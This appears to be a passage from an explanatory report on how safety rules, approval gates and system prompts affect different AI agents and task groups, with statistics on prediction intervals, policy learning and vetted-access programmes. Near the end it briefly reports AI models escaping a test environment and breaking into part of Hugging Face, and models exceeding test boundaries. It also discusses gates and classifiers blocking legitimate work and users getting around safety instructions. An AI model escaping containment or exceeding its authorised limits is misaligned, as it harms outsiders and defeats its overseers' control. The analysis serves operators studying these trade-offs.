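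Exchangeability is doubtful for an AI model whose starting level is already known. Claude, for example, started so high that it could gain at most 20 points. A new AI model with a similar start could not gain 59 points, the upper end of the prediction interval. Higgins and colleagues suggest including a feature like this in the statistical model when it matters, and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable.

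Models from the same company may also behave similarly, in which case six of them provide less information than six unrelated models. But a shared developer is also an unreliable predictor of similar results. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested their own company's check on tool calls with four models. Without the check, GPT-5.2 carried out unsafe tool calls in 8.0% of cases and its successor, GPT-5.3, in 16.8%. The check lowered these rates by 2.8 and 3.6 percentage points, respectively.

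A different check, which examined only the agent's text, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate by 5.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.8. Verma and colleagues conclude that the best safeguard depends on the model. But with at most 400 scenarios per model, the gap between these two effects is barely larger than chance would explain, and it is the largest of six possible gaps. The evidence that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 had different starting rates is much stronger.

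Prediction intervals are also less reliable when they are based on few results. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) re-examined seven trials of an antidepressant. On average, the drug improved a depression score by 3.6 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.0. The widest prediction interval ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.9 points worse.

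They then simulated thousands of similar cases. Most methods' 95% intervals contained only 80% to 90% of new true effects on average. Many single intervals were far too wide, and some were much too narrow, which can happen when a set has few trials and their results agree by chance. The GAP gains should be less affected because the models differ by much more than sampling error, but if the six models happened to respond alike, the interval would still be too narrow.

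The exact formula is partly a matter of convention. Higgins and colleagues use a slightly larger c, which widens the interval for the seventh model to about −5 to 61. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this choice as an ad hoc allowance for not knowing t exactly.

All these intervals apply to a new model that faces the same 42 scenarios. Predictions for a new kind of task are more uncertain, because the paragraph's effect also varied between fields.

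### One gate, six agents and three kinds of work

A wide prediction interval is a reason to look for features that predict which agents a rule will help. The agent's performance under the old rule is an obvious candidate, and a recent test of an approval gate seems to support using it.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that blocks actions an agent could not easily undo. For each tool that changes data, they recorded by hand whether another action can reverse it and at what cost. Before each call to such a tool, the gate uses these notes to look for a way to reverse the call, and scores how reversible it is from 0 to 1. A full reversal scores close to 1, a reversal that incurs a fee scores less, and sending an email scores 0. If the score is below 0.80, or the gate finds no way to reverse the call, it blocks the call and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

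They tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with a small language model playing the customer. Each of six agents attempted 50 tasks in each domain, three times with the gate and three times without, making 150 attempted runs per agent and domain under each condition. The table shows the mean reward, a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task correctly.

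| Agent | Airline, no gate | Change with gate | Retail, no gate | Change with gate | Telecom, no gate | Change with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | 0.21 | −0.10 | 0.03 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | 0.05 | +0.03 | 0.01 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
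| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.09 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | 0.38 | −0.21 | 0.33 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations, and the mean change overall was about −0.015. The gate cut gpt-oss-120B's reward in retail by more than half, but an operator who saw only the mean would conclude that the gate hardly matters.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Some runs crashed, including 84 of the 150 gated retail runs with Gemini. Kang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs, matched by task and attempt, in which neither run crashed. Four combinations showed a clear gain and four others showed a clear loss. Llama's gain in the airline domain shrank from 0.18 to 0.14. Matching doesn't remove all bias, because the runs that crashed may have been unusual.

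The reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented. The gate blocked 1,745 actions, and nobody judged which of them would have been harmful. In retail, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may be entitled to.

Another test casts doubt on whether judging reversibility helped. Kang and colleagues restricted the gate to accepting only actions that another tool exactly reverses. The airline has no such actions, so the gate vetoed nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 rise with the full gate in the same series of tests.

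### Why weaker agents can seem to gain more

In all three domains, the agents that did best without the gate tended to lose the most from it. For each domain, Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the six agents' change in reward to their starting reward. The slopes were −0.76 for airline, −0.67 for retail and −0.31 for telecom. A slope of −0.76 means that for an agent with a starting reward 0.10 higher, the change in reward was 0.076 lower.

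Chance alone can produce a negative slope when agents' changes in score are plotted against their scores under the old rule. Suppose six agents each have a true completion rate of 40%, and a new rule has no effect. In a test of the old rule, one agent scores 44% by chance and another scores 36%. Under the new rule, both will probably score close to 40%, so the first will seem to lose about 4 points and the second to gain about 4. The expected slope is −1.

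The problem arises because the starting level appears twice, once by itself and once inside the change. Luck that raises the measured starting level lowers the measured change by the same amount. If the rule's true effect is unrelated to the starting level, the expected slope is

slope from noise = −(sampling variance of the starting levels) / (total variance of the measured starting levels)

In the airline domain, each starting reward has a standard error of about 0.04, or a sampling variance of 0.0016, while the measured starting rewards have a variance of 0.0226. Noise alone would therefore produce slopes of about −0.07 in airline, −0.05 in retail and −0.04 in telecom. Noise also flattens any real relationship, so correcting for both effects changes the airline slope only from −0.76 to about −0.75. The matched runs give similar slopes of −0.71, −0.63 and −0.32.

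Almost all of the pattern therefore remains to be explained. With the gate, the agents' airline rewards ranged from 0.39 to 0.54, compared with 0.28 to 0.66 without it. A gate that blocks nearly everything could have this effect. An agent that can't change bookings, however capable it is, passes only the tasks where the correct answer is to leave the booking alone. This would raise the rewards of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. Another possible explanation is that strong agents made fewer mistakes for the gate to catch.

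Six agents are too few to establish what predicts the change. The two strongest agents in the airline domain were also the largest of those whose size is public, so size might predict the change nearly as well as starting reward does.

The lines also don't carry over to new kinds of work. The airline line predicts an average gain of 0.19 in retail, but the agents lost 0.10 on average there. Predicting no change would have been more accurate.

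An operator can avoid the statistical trap by testing the old rule in two sets of runs, using the first to measure the starting level and the second as the old result when calculating the change. Luck in the first set then doesn't affect the calculated change.

### Signals that predict which tasks will flip

An operator may also want to predict which tasks will fail under a new rule, perhaps to send them to a person. The closest evidence comes from model updates. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs of negative flips. Their main tests covered five updates within model families, such as Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

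The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signals compare the two versions of the model. *Likelihood drift*, for example, measures how much more probable an answer is under one version than under the other.

Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen task that stayed correct. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. They first scored confidence alone, then checked whether adding another signal improved the score on tasks not used for fitting. The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the five updates, with likelihood drift measured on the new model's answers.

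| Test | Score for confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift | Updates where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 | 2 of 5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 | 4 of 5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 | 4 of 5 |

On MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the old model's uncertainty rarely added anything. Likelihood drift helped more often with harder mathematics and programming, but the best signal changed from one update to the next. Combining several signals usually did no better than using the best single one.

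Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer explains part of this pattern. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it contains most of the useful information. A program can look fluent but fail because of one line, so a model may be confident about the program as a whole even when it fails. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Chance probably explains some of the variation too, since each HumanEval comparison included only 10 to 17 negative flips.

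These scores also depend on knowing which tasks the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, which are not negative flips.

Even a signal that catches many negative flips may not improve results. Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one programming test, likelihood drift caught 31% of the negative flips, twice as many as confidence did, but overall accuracy didn't change because the old model failed some rerouted tasks that the new one would have got right. In another programming test, a different comparison between versions caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

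Sheng and Lu leave changes to system prompts for future work. Comparing one model under two prompts would avoid an obstacle they met when comparing model versions, which may split text into different tokens. But their signals require access to a model's internal numbers, which most commercial providers don't offer in full. When an operator can check answers automatically, running the tasks under both rules and counting the flips is more reliable than predicting them.

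### Changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each representing the text as lists of numbers. If a system prompt changes these representations more in one model than in another, it might also change that model's behaviour more. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this idea in *The System Prompt Illusion*, using 17 open-weight models, 20 short system prompts and 100 general questions.

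For each prompt, they calculated the share of layers in which a model's representations clearly differed from those without a prompt. Averaged over the prompts, this share ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. They then measured how much the wording of each model's answers varied from one prompt to another. Models with changes in a larger share of layers tended to vary their wording more, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly).

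Some of the prompts required a format such as bullet points, which changes the wording almost automatically. Without those prompts, the correlation was 0.65. The published p-value of 0.032 fits a sample of 11 models better than one of 17, so the evidence for this correlation may be weaker than it looks. Six of the 17 models are different sizes of Qwen 2.5, so they aren't independent evidence.

This measure is more limited for safety rules because it predicts how much a prompt changes a model's wording, not whether the prompt makes the model more or less careful. An instruction that told the model it had no restrictions changed almost the same layers as the instructions to refuse harmful requests.

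The safety prompts also changed few layers, 7% on average compared with 50% for prompts that assigned a persona. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, which helps explain why users can get around the instructions. But they used ordinary questions, and there is little reason to expect a rule against helping with crime to change the answer to a harmless question. A safety paragraph changed behaviour considerably on the forbidden requests in the GAP benchmark. A useful test for an operator would measure internal changes on dangerous requests and compare them with changes in the share of safe runs.

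### Testing the prediction on an agent left out

All of these predictors can look convincing on the agents used to find them. *Leave-one-agent-out testing* checks whether a predictor would have worked on an agent it had not seen:

1. For each tested agent, record the rule's effect and any features known beforehand, such as the starting level or the exposure in a silent run.
2. Leave out one agent and fit the prediction model to the others.
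3. Predict the effect on the missing agent from its features. Also predict that it will equal the average of the others.
4. Repeat this for every agent, and compare the two sets of predictions by their typical error, the square root of the mean squared error.
5. Use the model only if it clearly beats the average.

Agents that share a language model should be left out together. If Qwen3-8B's retail results stay in the data while its airline results are left out, the statistical model is fitted to some results from the same agent it is supposed to predict.

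The next table applies the procedure to the GAP and POLAR results, leaving out one of the six models at a time within each test. The predictions come from a straight line based on the starting level. For POLAR, one point is 0.01 of reward.

| Test | Typical error, average of the others (points) | Typical error, line from starting level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GAP safety paragraph | 12 | 23 |
| POLAR, airline | 13 | 5 |
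| POLAR, retail | 12 | 2 |
| POLAR, telecom | 5 | 5 |

The starting level predicts the gate's effect well in airline and retail. In telecom, the line and the average are about equally accurate, so the operator should use the average. The line has a small unfair advantage in the POLAR rows because the same runs supply both the starting level and the change. With separate runs for the starting level, the line's errors would probably be about 7, 4 and 5 points, still clearly smaller than the average's in airline and retail.

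For the safety paragraph, the line predicts the gain much less accurately than the average does, mainly because of Claude. The other five models start with between 21% and 33% safe runs, and among them a higher start goes with a slightly larger gain. Extending that line to Claude, which starts at 80%, predicts a gain of 65 points, but Claude could gain at most 20. Capping both predictions at the largest possible gain reduces the typical errors to 11.5 points for the line and 10.5 for the average.

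Even elaborate methods are worth comparing with a simple forecast, since OpenAI's Deployment Simulation did not beat a forecast of no change for GPT-5.4.

If no predictive model beats the average, the operator can use the average with its prediction interval and run a small test on the new agent. In the GAP case, predicting a seventh model's gain from the other six has a standard error of about 12 points. About 30 independent runs of the seventh model under each prompt would measure its gain equally well.

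## Deciding what to do when the effects differ

Once an operator knows which agents a rule hurts, they can keep the rule, reword it, apply it only to some models or tasks, exempt vetted users, compensate those who lose out, or withdraw it. The choice depends on how much lost work they would accept to prevent an incident, and on how much it matters who bears the loss.

### What Anthropic did with its own rules

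Anthropic has tried most of these options. It accepted the near-total block on biology questions in Fable 5 because, it said, the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. It then reworded the written rules from which the biology classifier learns what to allow, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier.

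With Claude Code, Anthropic withdrew changes altogether. After lowering the default reasoning effort, it first made the setting easier to notice and change, but most users stayed on the lower default, so it restored the old one. An opt-out may therefore help few of the people a change hurts. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation, which treated people who had lost days of work the same as people who had noticed nothing. Its promise to test every prompt change on each model makes a narrower remedy possible, since it can remove a line for the model it harms and keep it for the others.

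Treating groups differently requires a way to tell them apart. Export controls barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone in June 2026.

### Four ways to choose

In the invented fleet, the approval gate costs security testing 150 completed tasks a day, while the other groups together gain 100. Exempting security testing turns a loss of 50 tasks a day into a gain of 100. But suppose the gate also prevents three incidents a day in security testing, such as a test that knocks a client's server offline. If one incident does as much damage as the loss of *c* completed tasks, the exemption pays only if

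3c < 150

which means that an incident has to cost less than 50 tasks.

A reworded gate might be better than both the full gate and the exemption. Suppose a new version lets agents act without approval on any system the client has listed in writing, and that this restores 100 of the 150 lost tests while still preventing two of the three incidents. This version is better than the exemption if one incident is worse than losing 25 tests, and better than the full gate if one incident is less bad than losing 100.

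The next table assumes that the loss from an incident has an 80% chance of being 10 tasks and a 20% chance of being 150, for an average of 38. All values are in completed tasks a day, except in the last column.

| Choice | Change in completed tasks | Incidents prevented | Net value if an incident costs 10 | Net value if it costs 150 | Average net value | Largest regret | Worst group's loss (points) |
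|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Exempt security testing | +100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 2 |
| Reword the gate | +50 | 2 | 70 | 350 | 126 | 50 | 10 |
| Keep the full gate | −50 | 3 | −20 | 400 | 64 | 120 | 30 |

The table counts incidents only in security testing, which makes withdrawal look better than it is.

An operator who wants the best average result would reword the gate. Choosing by the average requires a probability for each possible loss, and it ignores who ends up worse off.

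*Regret* is the gap between the value of a choice and the value of the best choice available. If an incident turns out to be as bad as losing 150 tasks, the exemption is worth 100 and the full gate 400, so the regret of the exemption is 300. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the reworded gate. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests thinking of regret as compensation. If a decision maker had to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment, the worst-case regret would be the most they could owe.

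Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the worst case. If the operator could not reword the gate, the rule would keep the full gate if the worst-case loss were 150 tasks, but choose the exemption if it were below 90. Opocher notes that the worst cases in theoretical results are often implausible and suggests ruling out those that the data contradict.

A third approach is to forbid any choice that makes a group worse off by more than a set margin. With a margin of 5 points, only withdrawal and the exemption qualify, and the exemption is worth more. The margin protects small groups, but it would lead to choosing the exemption even if an incident were as bad as losing a thousand tasks. Applying it also takes a lot of data. A test with 80% power needs about 800 tasks under each rule, or just over three days of security testing, to show with 95% confidence that a harmless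 rule makes a group worse off by less than 5 points.

Finally, the operator can give extra weight to those who lose. If every lost task counts double, the exemption has an average value of 80, the reworded gate 56 and the full gate −106. The exemption then beats the full gate as long as an incident counts for less than 100 tasks, instead of 50. But the people an incident harms may be worse off than anyone who loses a task. If their losses also count double, the break-even point returns to 50.

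### How uncertain numbers move the answer

The break-even cost is the number of lost tasks divided by the number of prevented incidents, and the number of prevented incidents is usually much less certain. Suppose the operator splits security testing evenly between the old rule and the gate for ten days. The 2,500 tests under the old rule cause 20 incidents, and the 2,500 under the gate cause 5. At that rate, applying the gate to all the security testing would prevent three incidents a day.

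If incidents are independent, the difference of 15 has a standard error of √(20 + 5), or 5. The true number prevented could therefore be from about one to five a day, while the loss of 150 tasks is accurate to within about 13. The break-even point could be as low as 30 tasks per incident or as high as 145. An operator who considers one incident as bad as losing 10 tasks can safely grant the exemption, and one who puts the figure at 300 can safely refuse. If the figure is near 50, more days of testing would help.

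More testing would help less with estimating the losses from the worst incidents. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 incidents each lead to the loss of 10 tasks, and the other is a disaster that leads to the loss of 100,000. The average loss is then about 110 tasks per incident, and the exemption now loses more tasks than it gains. The exemption would lead to such a disaster only about once in 11 months, so a ten-day test would almost certainly miss it.

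### When the biggest loser is also the biggest risk

A rule often damages useful work most in the group where it prevents the most harm, because high exposure increases both effects. Biology is the clearest case. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. But Anthropic found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The biologists' losses were therefore a reason to improve the rule, but not enough to justify removing it.

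The size of a group's loss is a poor guide to whether it should get an exemption. Suppose data analysis loses 20 tasks a day to the gate, which prevents one incident there every ten days. That is 200 lost tasks per prevented incident, compared with 50 in security testing. If an incident is as bad as losing 100 tasks, the operator should exempt data analysis, even though it loses only 2 points. The operator should keep the full gate on security testing, which loses 30 points, unless a reworded gate is available.

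### Learning whom to exempt

With many kinds of task, an operator could let software decide where the rule should apply. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, show how to do this with the doubly robust scores φ described earlier. A policy π(x) equals 1 if tasks with features x get the new rule and 0 if they keep the old one. The operator first specifies a set of acceptable policies, such as short decision trees that use only the task's subject and the agent's permissions. The software then picks the policy that maximises

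(1/n) Σ [2π(Xᵢ) − 1] × φᵢ

The bracket is +1 where the policy applies the new rule and −1 where it doesn't, so the sum is largest when the policy applies the rule only to tasks that the rule helps.

The outcome has to be a single number that includes safety, such as completed tasks minus *c* times the number of incidents. When *c* is 40, the scores in security testing average −6 points, so the policy exempts security testing from the gate. When *c* is 60, they average +6 points, so the policy keeps the gate.

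Athey and Wager prove that, in large samples, the learned policy falls short of the best acceptable one by an amount on the order of

√(VC / n)

where n is the number of tasks and VC, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of policies is. If the operator can switch the rule on or off separately in each of k groups, VC is k. Going from 4 groups to 20 therefore makes this limit about 2.2 times as large, and it takes five times as many tasks to bring it back down. Athey and Wager credit earlier work by Kitagawa and Tetenov with showing that a nearly best policy doesn't require accurate estimates of every effect. The software only has to get the sign right where the effects are large.

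These guarantees have limits in a fleet of agents. The method maximises an average, so it will choose a policy that harms a small group if that raises the average, unless the operator excludes such policies. It also assumes that tasks don't affect each other, but agents share queues. Exempting security testing would remove 375 of the 1,700 daily approval requests. The average wait for the remaining requests would fall from 6.5 minutes to about 2.4, according to the queueing formula used earlier, which might eliminate much of the loss in data analysis.

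Opocher points out that most of this theory also assumes that the policy will apply to the same population that supplied the data. An exemption can break this assumption because users who know that security tests skip the gate have a reason to label other work as security testing.

### Access programmes for vetted users

AI companies have mostly handled this problem by checking who is asking. As early as May 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the request alone is not enough, because someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code could be planning to fix them or to exploit them.

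The most detailed public rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
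| Specialized | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The higher tiers require background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of the team's work. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier. No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees violations. It warns that approved users will still encounter some mistaken blocks. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a security tester who asks about biology faces the same biology safeguards as anyone else. Biologists can apply to a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

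Customers of OpenAI's biology programme also take on legal duties. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, they must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims if someone uses their access in violation of the terms. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create high friction for researchers doing beneficial work, but it offers this special access only to select institutions.

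Exempt users may also give up some privacy. Anthropic normally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data. In late October 2026, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that members feared they would be training their own competitors. OpenAI then clarified that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

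### Uniform or tailored rules

A uniform rule is easier to audit because an inspector checks only one wording and one setting. If four groups can each have the gate on or off, there are 16 possible combinations. Defenders of tailored rules reply that good records can make exemptions just as accountable. For the most capable systems, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes access by legitimate need, with identity checks, logs and revocation, so that every use can be traced to a responsible party. This answers the concern about tracing misuse, but the operator still has to test more combinations.

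Uniform rules are also harder to exploit. Any exemption gives attackers a reason to pose as members of the exempt group, and the agent is bad at judging who belongs. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Tying the exemption to a verified account instead of the user's own statements stops attackers from getting it just by lying to the agent. A vetted employee with bad intentions could still misuse it, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting won't prevent all misuse.

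Exemptions also cause disputes over who qualifies. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. Even without political involvement, paperwork favours large organisations. Anthropic offers small testing firms another route into its Red Team tier, but they still need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Uniform rules cause disputes too, such as the biologists' complaints about Fable 5, which concerned a rule that applied to everyone.

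The main argument for tailored rules is that they allow useful work that a uniform rule would block, and in security some of that work prevents harm. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for giving defenders better access than attackers, for example by using classifiers that let authorised researchers through. However, legitimate users can also cause accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Some tests of this kind deliberately use weaker safeguards, though the company also attributed the incidents to the test set-ups and the models' growing abilities.

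For most fleets, the best starting point is a uniform rule with a few exemptions that the operator can verify, log and revoke. An exemption makes sense when a group loses many tasks for each incident prevented and the operator can reliably tell what belongs to it. If membership is easy to fake, rewording the rule for everyone is safer.

### Who bears the harm

Counting an incident as 50 lost tasks hides the fact that incidents and lost tasks harm different people. Under the full gate, the security testers lose work, and their clients lose tests that might have found a weakness. Under the exemption, the testers benefit, but an incident would harm a client or someone who never agreed to the test. OpenAI's models did this kind of harm in the summer of 2026, when they escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and code. According to Johnson,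 OpenAI trained its next security model partly on a simulation of that incident.

Compensation can correct some of this imbalance. If an incident does as much harm as losing 60 tasks, the full gate prevents harm equal to 180 lost tasks a day in security testing, while losing 150. The operator could compensate the testers in full and still gain overall, but the clients who missed a test would get nothing. OpenAI's requirement that customers cover third parties' claims instead makes exempt users pay for harm to outsiders. However, it applies only when they break the terms, and no customer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

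### A one-page report

A short report should show which groups the change makes worse off, how sure the operator is and what would change the decision. Before seeing any results, the operator should write down the groups, the assumed cost of an incident and what would trigger withdrawing the change. The example below describes the invented fleet after an evenly split ten-day test. Its intervals assume that tasks are independent.

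| Group | Tasks a day | Exposure | Completed, old rule | Completed, new rule | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 20% | 80% | 82% | +2 (+1.4 to +2.6) |
| Customer service | 2,500 | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0 (−1.0 to +1.0) |
| Data analysis | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 78% | −2 (−3.6 to −0.4) |
| Security testing | 500 | 75% | 80% | 50% | −30 (−32.5 to −27.5) |

| Item | Entry |
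|---|---|
| Rule and comparison | Approval before any change outside the workspace, compared with no approval |
| Worst group | Security testing, which the operator named in advance because of its high exposure |
| Safety effect | 5 incidents in security testing with the gate and 20 without it, or about one to five prevented a day across all traffic |
| Who bears the harm | With the gate, security testers and their clients; with an exemption, clients and outsiders whose systems a test damages |
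| Decision | Exempt security testing, assuming that an incident costs 20 completed tasks |
| What would change it | A cost above 25 tasks favours the reworded gate, and a cost above 100 favours the full gate |
| Not tested | Approval times with the whole fleet under the gate, models added since the test, damage that appears after ten days |
| Trigger for withdrawing the gate | A loss of more than 5 points in any group still under it, according to a sequential test |
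| Trigger for ending the exemption | Twice the expected four incidents a day over a week, or any incident that damages an outsider's system |
| Person responsible | A named manager who can switch off the gate or the exemption the same day |
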